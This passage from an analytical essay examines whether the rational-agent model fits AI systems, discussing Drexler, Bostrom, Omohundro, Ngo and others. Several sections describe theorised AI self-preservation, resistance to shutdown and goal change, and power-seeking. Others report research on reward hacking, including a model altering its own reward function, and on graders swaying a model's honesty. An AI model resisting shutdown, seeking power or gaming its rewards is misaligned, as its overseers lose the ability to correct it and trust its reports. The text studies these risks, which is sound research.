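# Is the rational-agent model too narrow to describe intelligent systems in general?

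## The rational-agent model and its role in AI safety

The rational-agent model describes a system as a single decision-maker that uses its beliefs and preferences to choose the action with the best expected outcome. Economists and philosophers developed it as an account of choice under uncertainty, and AI researchers later adopted it as a model of intelligent machines. Much work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, also treats an advanced AI as a single agent pursuing a goal, and sees the danger as the AI having the wrong goal. In 2019 Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that this model is too narrow to describe intelligent systems in general, because many capable systems are predictors, tools or assemblies of components. How much the objection matters depends on what the model includes and how people use it.

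### Beliefs, utilities and a choice about an umbrella

An agent, in the loosest sense, is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The model adds beliefs and preferences. Beliefs are probabilities: how likely the agent takes each possible state of the world to be. Preferences take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers more. The expected utility of an action $A$ is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

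$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. An expected-utility maximiser always chooses the action for which this sum is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Carrying the umbrella and staying dry has utility 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. The utilities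 must therefore represent how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change any choice.

The formula does not restrict what the agent prefers. Utility need not be money or pleasure, and the preferences need not be selfish. An agent that prefers to give its money away fits the formula as well as one that prefers to keep it.

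Why should anyone's preferences take this form? The best-known answer is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, and which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, restates for a modern audience. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. There are four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
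- Transitivity: an agent that prefers the first lottery to the second, and the second to the third, also prefers the first to the third. Preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: a very small change in the probabilities does not abruptly reverse a preference.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them alone. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

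If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. The agent therefore behaves *as if* it maximised expected utility, but it need not store a utility function or calculate anything. The two sides disagree about what, if anything, this "as if" claim rules out.

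The conditions are disputed even for people. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rivals to the theory, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four standing challenges to it: infinite value, goods that cannot readily be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Levine adds the practical objection that the classical model assumes unlimited computing power, since an agent would have to update its beliefs perfectly and then search an exponentially large space of possible futures. No real system can do that, so the model is at best an idealisation.

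### How AI took the model over

The standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, includes a version of the same idea. For any sequence of things it has perceived, a rational agent should choose the action that it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given that evidence and its built-in knowledge (quoted in Desai and Riedl, 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*). The performance measure serves as the utility function. Russell and Norvig also expect a "computer agent" to do more than an ordinary program by operating autonomously, persisting over time, adapting to change, and creating and pursuing goals.

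Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went further and defined intelligence itself as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They reviewed definitions by psychologists, noticed that nearly all describe an individual who interacts with an environment and succeeds at something, and condensed them into this one.

Their formal version works in turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent replies with an action, the environment answers with a new observation and reward, and so on. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but since the environment determines what earns reward, this single goal can stand in for winning at chess, solving a puzzle or guessing the result of coin tosses. To score an agent $\pi$, Legg and Hutter take every computable environment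 $\mu$ in which total reward cannot exceed 1, work out the total reward $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ that the agent can expect there, and add up the results:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The term $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves that environment's weight. Under this numerical form of Occam's razor, an agent with little evidence does better on average if it bets on the simpler explanation of what it has seen.

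Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low on this measure because it excels in one environment and is useless in the rest. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far, considers all possible futures, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, since no program can compute $K$ in general, but it remains a reference point. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) treats it as the standard approach to general reinforcement learning and extends it from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions.

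Legg and Hutter grant that a system might be intelligent, in an abstract sense, without having any objective, but they set this case aside, arguing that such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Yet a program that translates sentences on request has no evident objective in the world, and its skill is both easy to observe and useful. A defender can reply that whoever tests the program supplies the goal, and that their measure puts no limits on how an agent works inside. This reply is fair, but it means that a high score shows that the system does well by the tester's standard, not that it has a goal of its own.

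### Definition, design target, prediction

People use the rational-agent model for at least three different jobs, and an objection to one of them may leave the others untouched.

The rational-agent model can serve as a definition of intelligence, as it does for Legg and Hutter. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) judges such definitions by four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed: closeness to the ordinary concept, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. Meeting one requirement can make it harder to meet another. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests test, which gave researchers something to measure but left out animals, infants and anyone else unable to take the test. Boring admitted that the definition was narrow and accepted that limitation. Drexler similarly objects that the rational-agent model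 leaves out predictors and tools.

The model can also be a design target. An engineer may decide to build an expected-utility maximiser by specifying a reward and training a system to maximise it. Whether people should build such systems is a separate question from whether the model defines intelligence well. Someone who thinks it a bad definition can still agree that such systems are possible and that some laboratory will try to build one.

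Finally, the model can be used to predict what a future system will do, by assuming that it will act as an expected-utility maximiser would. Economists have long predicted human behaviour this way, with mixed success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory makes faulty predictions about human decisions in many real situations, and that this leaves open whether people *ought* to decide by it. The assumption is just as open to doubt for machines. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adopts it as the usual one in the safety literature but calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption".

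The dispute that Drexler opened is mostly about definition and prediction. It is prediction that produces the alarming conclusions.

### From the model to the risk

The argument from the rational-agent model to catastrophe rests on two claims, best known from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's intelligence and its final goal can vary independently, so a system of almost any ability could in principle have almost any goal. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A very capable system might have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating the digits of pi forever. The reasoning is that a search for the best plan works equally well whatever the plan is for. Bostrom argues that the thesis holds even if there are moral facts that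 would motivate any fully rational being, because a system could plan very well without the faculty needed to grasp them.

Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't by itself predict how a system will behave. That prediction comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. It also has a reason to resist changes to its present goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it later. Bostrom allows exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goals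 so that others could trust it to keep a bargain.

Steve Omohundro had reached much the same list a few years earlier, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), and by a bolder route. The transcript of a conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), lays out the steps with a robot whose only goal is to play chess:

1. A powerful enough system can modify its own software, and an improvement made early pays off for the rest of its existence.
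2. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. Markets and natural selection remove only those flaws that a rival is already exploiting, whereas a system redesigning itself has reason to remove every flaw it can afford to.
3. The limit of this process is an expected-utility maximiser with an explicit utility function.
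4. Such a system will guard that function against change. It will also resist shutdown, since a robot that is switched off plays no more chess, and it will gather resources, since more of them help with almost any goal.

Omohundro applies this to almost every sufficiently powerful AI, whatever its architecture, and calls the results "drives". *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes them as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Bostrom finds the term misleading because it suggests a psychological pull like hunger. His own version also assumes less than Omohundro's, requiring only that the system has a goal and reasons well about how to reach it, not that all designs converge on one architecture.

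Omohundro's argument assumes that a system has a goal. He introduces this condition at the start of his talk by defining an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish a goal by acting in the world. Under that definition, a conclusion about goal-pursuing systems applies to intelligent systems in general. A critic can accept every later step and still question which systems the definition covers.

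The argument that these tendencies would lead to catastrophe needs further premises, which Tarsney spells out. One is that it is hard to be confident, before releasing a system, that training has removed the unwanted tendency. Another is that a superhuman system that seeks power is likely to cause disaster. Tarsney is unsure how strong the whole argument is. He finds some truth in the narrower claim that power is useful for most goals, but also proves that in many situations no suitable measure of power ranks all of an agent's options, so the claim yields no prediction there. It is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. AIXI is the extreme case, and Wyeth and Hutter think it would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it.

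### Language models and what the industry means by an agent

The AI systems now in wide use are neural networks and did not come out of decision theory. A neural network is a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure changes step by step to reduce some measure of error. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a text. In the first stage, called pretraining, they train it on an enormous body of writing. The error at this stage measures how badly the model predicts text and does not depend on outcomes in the outside world.

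Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, a reward function scores its actions, and training adjusts how it chooses actions so that it earns more reward. This step most resembles Legg and Hutter's set-up. Even so, Levine points out that a system trained to earn a reward often does not seek that reward once in use. Wyeth and Hutter describe next-token prediction as the primary training method for the most advanced systems, but say that reinforcement learning still plays an important role.

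The word "agent" has also acquired a commercial meaning. The first chatbots only answered prompts, but their successors browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long projects. In the usual design, as Tarsney describes it, a person states an objective in ordinary language, a language model drafts a plan, and surrounding software carries it out and returns the results so the model can revise the plan. Desai and Riedl define AI agents as software that perceives the world, can reason, and acts autonomously on a user's instructions. In their example, a user asks an agent to plan and book a two-week trip to Bora Bora, and within the hour the trip is booked and paid for. In this sense, a program counts as an agent because of what it can do, whether or not its choices would fit any single utility function.

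## The argument that the model is too narrow

In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) said that the people who first thought about advanced AI had no advanced systems to study, so they started with the only intelligent actors they knew, human beings, and abstracted from them to get a rational agent with a utility function. He based an objection to the rational-agent model on this account in a technical report of the same name (2019).

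The rational-agent model leaves out the content of a human mind, such as its particular values, goals and limits, but keeps the mind's role in guiding an organism's decisions. Drexler calls what remains a "mind-shaped slot". Anyone who describes an AI system as a rational agent assumes that its intelligence fills that slot. Drexler concludes that although the model is broad, it is "too narrow to serve as a general model of intelligent systems".

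Bostrom warned readers not to expect humanlike machines, because human minds form a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds. Drexler agrees and argues that minds of every kind form a tiny cluster in the larger space of possible intelligent systems. One system he places outside this cluster is a coordinated pool of AI resources that could together do theoretical physics, discuss and design spacecraft, and automate the development of better AI. He sees no fundamental difference between these tasks and translating languages or learning games, which existing systems already do without anyone regarding them as minds.

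This passage contains an argument from origin and an argument from coverage, and the argument from origin is much weaker. The model's origin in an idealised human does not show that it fails for anything else. Probability theory grew out of questions about gambling and works well in fields unrelated to it. A model's history can suggest where to look for a hidden assumption, but a critic still has to find the assumption and show that it is false of some system.

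According to the argument from coverage, the rational-agent model isn't general if some highly capable systems don't fit it, wherever the model came from. Drexler's favourite example is a translation program, a fixed function that takes in one string of characters and returns another. Knowing more history, chemistry and psychology would make it a better translator without making it an agent.

Drexler acknowledges that a fixed function cannot violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and neither can a system that acts only once or values all outcomes equally. On the loosest reading, the rational-agent model therefore covers the translator, though we learn almost nothing about the translator from it. The objection that the model is too narrow makes sense only if "rational agent" means something more definite, such as a lasting decision-maker with goals in the world.

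### Evolved and engineered systems

To show how the human starting point shapes expectations, Drexler compares intelligent systems that evolved with those that engineers build.

| | Evolved | Engineered |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Separate organisms | Systems of components |
| Source of new abilities | Gradual evolution | Research and development |
| Source of new copies | Birth and growth | Downloading files |
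| Basis of learning | One individual's experience | Pooled training data |
| Transfer of knowledge | Teaching and imitation | Copying the model or its parameters |
| Abilities required | General life skills | Performance of a specific task |
| Measure of success | Reproductive fitness | Fitness for purpose |
| Self-modification | Necessary | Optional |
| Continuous existence | Necessary | Optional |
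| Action in the world | Necessary | Optional |

From this comparison he draws five assumptions that people often make about advanced AI and that he regards as tacitly biological. They assume that AI systems will:

- exist as individuals, when they could be sets of coordinated components;
- learn from their own experience, when developers can pool data from many sources;
- develop by modifying themselves, when developers can build and update them from outside;
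- exist continuously, when a computer can start them on demand and stop them afterwards;
- pursue goals in the world, when they could perform specific tasks.

The formula for expected utility doesn't require any of the first four assumptions. An agent in the formal sense could consist of a thousand programs, learn from pooled data, receive every update from its makers and run for one second a day. The assumptions come from how people use the model. In Omohundro's story about a chess robot, for instance, the robot rewrites its own software and guards its own existence.

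The fifth assumption isn't strictly part of the mathematics either, because a utility function can rank any outcomes, including the quality of a translated sentence. But Bostrom's prediction that agents will seek resources and self-preservation depends on it, because that prediction concerns agents whose goals extend into the future. A defender of the model can therefore give up the first four assumptions and lose little, but giving up the fifth would mean abandoning the model's most alarming prediction.

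"Optional" means that developers can leave a feature out, but they often have reason to include it. For example, Desai and Riedl describe software that books and pays for a holiday. It acts in the world because customers want it to.

### How much of the space lies outside the model?

Drexler grants that others have argued persuasively that mind-like superintelligence is an attractor, a kind of system that AI development tends towards, by design or by accident. He thinks the crucial question is the size of its basin of attraction, the range of starting points that would lead to it. He argues that this basin falls far short of covering all highly capable systems. He says researchers cannot chart the possible problems and solutions using rational-agent models alone, because "most of that space lies outside".

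Drexler's examples are better evidence that some possible intelligent systems fall outside the rational-agent model than that most do. There are infinitely many possible designs, so a claim about most of them requires a way to measure the space. Counting programs could give a different proportion from counting the functions that programs compute, or the designs an engineer might plausibly try. Legg and Hutter handled the same difficulty with environments by giving simpler ones more weight, but Drexler proposes no weighting for designs.

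The size of the mind-like cluster also doesn't determine the size of its basin, the range of starting points that lead to it. A marble placed anywhere in a bowl rolls to the same tiny spot at the bottom. Mind-like systems could likewise be a tiny part of what is possible and still be where most development ends.

Besides, nobody picks AI designs at random. Most printed pages make sense even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish, because writers choose what to put on the page. A forecast about AI has to concern the designs that companies will pay for and customers will use, and we can infer very little about those from how common a kind of design is among all possible designs.

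Drexler's main purpose, though, requires only that some intelligent systems fall outside the rational-agent model. He wants safety researchers to look for solutions beyond rational agents. If even one safe and useful design exists there, anyone who studies only rational agents will miss it, however small a share of possible designs it represents.

### Learning and competence

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Bostrom's later definition of superintelligence is similar. Drexler objects that such definitions fail to distinguish the ability to learn from the ability to perform. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, the expert could still solve those problems,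 and people would still call the expert intelligent.

The two abilities are tightly linked in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them. They train a system, fix its parameters and release it, and the released version can stay the same no matter how often people use it. Developers can also collect data from thousands of running copies, train an improved version centrally and send it to all of them.

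Whether competence requires learning matters for safety because a system that kept learning while working might drift away from the behaviour its developers had tested. If a system can be competent without learning, people can test a version and keep using it unchanged.

Developers can separate learning from competence, but competition may give them a reason not to. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, a reply to Drexler, Richard Ngo (2019) points out that a system able to pick up new tasks as fast as people do would be more efficient than a collection of fixed services, because it would not need retraining for each task.

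### Reward and utility

Drexler thinks it is a mistake to treat reward as the utility function of a system trained with reinforcement learning, even though the method looks much like the rational-agent model. Rewards adjust the agent's parameters during training, and the trained agent then does its job without receiving any.

The rewards do not behave like utilities during training either. When DeepMind researchers trained agents on several Atari games at once, the games scored points on different scales. The researchers had to keep adjusting the scores so that each game gave a useful learning signal at each stage. They could not simply rescale the scores and add them up as amounts of one good. Researchers also give agents extra rewards to guide them towards a goal, and these need not reflect how much the goal is worth. And because modern systems pool the experience of many copies, no copy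 learns only from its own rewards.

The AI researcher Alex Turner similarly argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes a network's habits, and that a trained agent will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish, for instance, strengthens the routines that recognise rubbish and put it away.

Turner has since defended this view but revised one argument for it. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner distinguishes two kinds of behaviour that people call reward hacking. Current systems often find unintended ways to pass a test, such as writing the expected answers into their code, but they rarely tamper with the reward mechanism itself. In an Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.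 The argument Turner revised, from 2022, was that a system could not seek reward early in training because it would not yet know what reward was. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about it from the start. Turner therefore now considers reward-seeking more likely.

A more recent experiment supports that revision somewhat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied saved versions of a model from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The experiment tested how much the model's behaviour depended on information about what the grader (the program or model that scores its answers) would reward.

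The researchers trained two copies of each saved version on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the style. If behaviour follows the grader, the copy whose documents said graders rewarded the style should use it more. This difference grew from the early to the late versions. It stayed small and comparatively flat when the documents instead described a disagreement between two authorities other than the graders.

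The pattern also appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. What the documents had said about which choice graders reward affected the late version's honesty far more than the early version's. As a check, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in grading. Its difference on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

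None of this makes reward a utility function. As Drexler says, the reward signal is still absent when a trained system runs, and the experiment cannot show whether the system pursues the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else. But a trained system can retain information about what graders reward and act on it, even when that conflicts with what a user asks for. Drexler's distinction correctly describes the training method but does not guarantee that training will produce a system indifferent to reward.

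### General intelligence as a pool of services

Drexler argues that intelligence need not come in the form of an agent, and he instead describes a generally intelligent system as comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program, within limits of time and resources. Drexler defines general intelligence as the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. If every capability is a potential service, general intelligence amounts to the service of developing new services.

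Suppose someone wants a system that designs aircraft. One service discusses the requirements with the customer. Others propose a design and build the system. Critics look for faults, a predictive model estimates which results people would disapprove of, and testers try the system before and after release. Data from its use then go into the next version. The pool of services can keep acquiring new abilities without any one of them having to contain all those abilities or rewrite itself.

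The same process can speed up AI research. As services take over more of the work of designing and training AI systems, the technology improves faster, and the improved technology takes over still more of the work. AI can therefore improve recursively without a self-improving agent at the centre. Drexler's model still includes agents as products. He counts a self-driving car as an agent because it plans and acts, but its task is limited.

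Drexler offers CAIS both as a description of how AI is developing and as a recommendation. He considers it fortunate that the two agree, since people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit the direction of development. But a recommendation is useful only if developers might otherwise do something else. Even if the description was accurate in 2019, it did not settle what they would build later.

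Ngo agrees that AI services will probably be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman general system. His main objection is that services become harder to make safe individually as they become more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo also doubts that complex work divides neatly into services. While writing his reply to Drexler, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which kept changing as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and pass them to another that writes the essay. A system can have internal parts without this problem, but Ngo expects them to work better if they emerge from unrestricted training than if people have to specify or understand their roles.

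This leads him to ask what counts as a service. If any part that does useful computation qualifies, then each lobe of the human brain is a service, and a person is a pool of services. CAIS avoids that result by requiring each service to perform a specific, known task. That requirement gives the model both its content and its safety advantages, so the case for CAIS depends heavily on whether services that meet it can survive competition.

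OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report, which gave the report its first test. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section and judged that its abstract model fitted the way AI had developed quite well, although he had not anticipated anything like the technology itself. Pretraining supported his separation of learning from competence, since a language model learns an enormous amount from text before it performs any task.

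Other parts had fared less well. Drexler had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He replied that general models are easy to adapt to particular roles. He also conceded that language models had significantly but not decisively weakened his earlier argument that combining many abilities in one system would be too complicated. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them even though he saw less need for them. Someone could also prompt a language model to play an agent with dangerous plans.

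If CAIS fits both a collection of narrow systems and one general system serving many roles, as these concessions imply, then it does not predict which of them developers will build. It is more useful as a way to organise and control capable systems than as a forecast of their architecture. Drexler's own account in 2023 was also modest. He meant to add to the agent-centred picture, and he took its concerns as given.

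### Creatures and resources

Drexler's most recent version of the argument, *The Resource Frame* (2026), puts less weight on the history of decision theory and more on how AI systems come into being. The first version, which he sent out in November 2025, was titled *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. People who think in what he calls the creature frame expect an intelligent system to pursue its own goals, preserve itself and resist constraints. In the resource frame, intelligence is a pool of capabilities that people can shape, combine and direct.

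The argument relies on a difference between what evolution selects and what AI development selects. Evolution selects whole organisms. One that dies before reproducing passes nothing on, so self-preservation became a condition for everything else an animal does. Machine learning selects parameters that reduce error on training tasks, and researchers select the architectures, data and training procedures that give useful results. Neither selects for the system's own survival. Drexler therefore expects what he calls responsive agency by default, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task. He compares this with the breeding of domestic animals such as dairy cattle, which give far more milk than their wild ancestors and need people to look after them.

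Drexler allows for a large complication, which he calls the mimicry channel. Language models learn from text by and about people, who want to go on living, seek power and make long-term plans. The models can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts them to. He thinks such patterns are easier to change than drives that organise a whole organism. This claim about how training works is plausible, but he gives no experiment to support it. He also mentions other routes to goal-directed behaviour, including reinforcement learning with extended interaction and companies that use AI to maximise profit.

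Because critics had often taken him to be claiming more than this, Drexler lists what he does not claim. He does not claim:

- that AI systems cannot behave in a goal-directed way, since they can and do;
- that the arguments for instrumental convergence are wrong, since they are correct under their stated conditions;
- that AI development is free of risk;
- that capable systems are automatically safe.

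He claims that current methods do not produce basic survival drives by default, and that people can organise highly capable AI so that it stays steerable. He also claims that the creature frame leads people to look for the risks in the wrong place, and that the resource frame better describes how AI develops.

Much of the disagreement is about what "by default" means. Training a system to predict text may have a different default result from long training by reinforcement. The OpenAI training run that Højmark and colleagues studied was meant to improve capabilities, but it also made behaviour more sensitive to graders. That sensitivity is far from a survival drive, so it does not refute Drexler. It does show that training can produce a general tendency that designers never chose as a target, so the list of targets is an unreliable guide to what a system will do.

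### Who has to prove what

Drexler adds that the two sides bear unequal burdens of proof. In his account, the creature-frame argument requires that dangerous autonomous agency emerge in all sufficiently capable AI, while the resource-frame reply requires only that some architectures and development paths keep capable systems bounded and steerable.

This reasoning is sound against anyone who makes the universal claim, since one counterexample refutes it. Omohundro came close to making that claim when he applied his drives to almost every sufficiently powerful AI. Bostrom did not, because his thesis concerns many agents and a wide range of goals.

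But fear of a catastrophe does not require the universal claim either. The worried side only has to claim that somebody, at some point, will build one dangerous agent that others cannot stop. Anyone who wants to rule out the danger has to show that no such agent will appear, or that people could contain every one that did. Ngo makes this point when he says that people should not rely on global coordination to prevent the building of agents with unlimited goals. Which side has more to prove therefore depends on whether the question is if capable AI must be like this or if anyone will build one that is.

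Today's bounded systems establish the existence claim, that bounded designs can work, only for today's level of ability. Drexler extends the claim to superintelligent systems, which still requires an answer to Ngo's dilemma about powerful services. Drexler's separate claim that the resource frame better describes how AI develops needs more than an example, because it is about what developers usually do.

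### A critique from complex-systems research

*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) also criticizes the agent model, but from outside the AI safety debate, drawing on biology and the study of complex systems. Gardner and Baulin share Drexler's suspicion that researchers have built human assumptions into the idea of an agent, but they classify systems differently. They reserve the word "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present arguably means only living organisms. "Agentic" systems, including those built on language models, give an impression of agency, and "non-agentic" systems are tools that do not give that impression.

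Part of their complaint is that researchers don't agree on what an agent is. Some formal definitions include thermostats and perhaps soap bubbles, while others require beliefs and intentions that are hard to measure in a machine. This differs from Drexler's objection that the model is too narrow, and partly contradicts it, since a definition that includes soap bubbles is too broad. The two complaints are compatible only if researchers switch between a loose definition that covers nearly everything and a strict one that supports interesting predictions.

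Gardner and Baulin also argue that language models are just operations on large arrays of numbers, and that describing them in terms of beliefs and goals adds nothing to the mathematics and can hide how they work. If that were a reason not to use the agent model for prediction, it would apply equally to people, whose brains are masses of cells exchanging signals. Yet knowing that someone wants to catch a train is still the quickest way to predict that they will run. Whether a machine is worth describing in terms of goals depends on how well the description predicts what it does.

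Gardner and Baulin's case is better where it concerns design. Models based on active inference, a theory that describes agents as acting and perceiving to minimise surprise, represent beliefs and preferences explicitly. Gardner and Baulin report that this can take more computation than reinforcement-learning methods that learn what to do more directly, though they say the comparison remains in dispute. They suggest that researchers also study intelligence that arises from many simple parts, as in ant colonies, or from the physical properties of materials.

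Gardner and Baulin also analysed the research literature. They found a lasting gap between critical theory and practical work, and that the most influential current debates centred on human bias in the idea of an agent. They take this as a sign of a paradigm under strain, but it is evidence about what researchers argue over. Engineers may be ignoring the critics because agent-based designs work. Gardner and Baulin also warn against abandoning such designs before anyone has thoroughly tested an alternative.

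## AI systems and tasks that the model does not fit

Whether the rational-agent model is too narrow depends on how well it describes particular systems. On the loosest reading it covers all of them, so a useful test needs the stricter picture behind the prediction that an AI will protect itself and gather resources. That picture is of a unitary agent, a system with one set of goals that persists over time and acts as a single decision-maker. It has five features:

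- One objective: the system ranks outcomes by a single standard, and its choices serve that standard.
- Persistence: its aims and memories carry over from one action to the next.
- Action in an open world: its outputs change surroundings whose possibilities nobody has listed in advance.
- Learning from its own experience: the results of its actions change how it acts later.
- A single point of decision: one process settles what the whole system does.

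A system can have each feature to a greater or lesser degree. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, including planning, learning and working without outside control. They see little reason to deny that a robotic vacuum cleaner or a sponge larva is a modest kind of agent. In *Computers Don't Want*, Lance Fortnow (2025) argues that computers are not agents at all, because they follow instructions and have no desires. Fortnow attributes behaviour that looks goal-oriented to training. But this argument applies equally to translation software and to software that books holidays, so it doesn't help decide which of the two the rational-agent model will describe well.

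Five kinds of system give quite different results:

| Feature | Translator | Pretrained language model | Recommender | Game player | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One objective | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits in part | Fits | Fits in part: for one task |
| Persistence | Does not fit | Fits in part: for one text | Fits in part | Fits in part: for one game | Fits in part: for one task |
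| Open world | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits in part | Does not fit | Fits |
| Own experience | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits | Fits, during training | Fits in part |
| Single decision point | Fits | Fits in part | Fits in part | Fits | Fits in part |

### Translators and protein-structure predictors

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, is a fixed function, like a translation program. It takes in a protein's amino-acid sequence and returns the positions of the protein's atoms. Each call is separate and leaves the program unchanged. As Chai and Railton note, people do not usually count such systems as agents, because they only predict and categorise. The translation program gets its one "fits" in the table only because a single function produces the whole output.

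The formula for expected utility still applies to the translator, but too easily. Suppose a bottle is labelled with the German word *Gift*, which means poison, and the translator returns "present". Let $U$ be any utility function.

1. Pick any two outcomes. Call the one with the higher utility $a$ and the other $b$. If they are equal, either can be $a$.
2. Suppose the translator believes that returning "present" leads to $a$ and that returning anything else leads to $b$.
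3. The expected utility of "present" is then $U(a)$, and the expected utility of every other output is $U(b)$.
4. Since $U(a) \geq U(b)$, returning "present" maximises expected utility.

The argument works for any $U$. The function could rank outcomes by how safe readers are, by how many of them drink the poison, or by the number of paperclips in the world, and the output would be optimal under all three. The translator keeps no record of what its outputs cause, so nothing inside it contradicts the beliefs in step 2.

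Requiring the beliefs to be true, as a defender of the model might, rules out many utility functions but never all of them. It always remains possible to use one that assigns 1 to returning exactly the string the translator returned and 0 to anything else. The same utility function can cover every other call too, because the translator is a fixed function and always returns the same output for the same input.

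So the translator has made a dangerous mistake that is not a fault under the rational-agent model. The same is true when a translator drops the "not" from a dosage instruction, turns Finnish's gender-neutral pronoun into "he" for a surgeon and "she" for a nurse, or writes fluent nonsense when the source language had little training text. A protein predictor can also return a neat structure for a stretch of chain that has no fixed shape. These are among the failures that matter most in such systems, and people need a standard from outside the system to describe them, such as what the German word means or where the atoms actually are.

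A defender of the rational-agent model can treat the standard for judging translations as a utility function that assigns 1 to a correct translation and 0 to a wrong one. But the goal then belongs to the tester, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, and the utility function predicts nothing beyond the error rate, so it gives no reason to expect the translation system to resist replacement.

A fixed function can still favour some answers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, say that a classifier trained only to match what it observes has no goal, whereas one that artificially gives a class double weight has a preference. By that test, a tumour detector that doctors have tuned to avoid missing cancers has a preference. This seems right, but the preference only affects the detector's answers, and the detector cannot plan to find more tumours.

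### Language models as simulators

A pretrained language model is a fixed function that takes in a text and returns a probability for each possible next token. To write a paragraph, ordinary software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and calls the model again.

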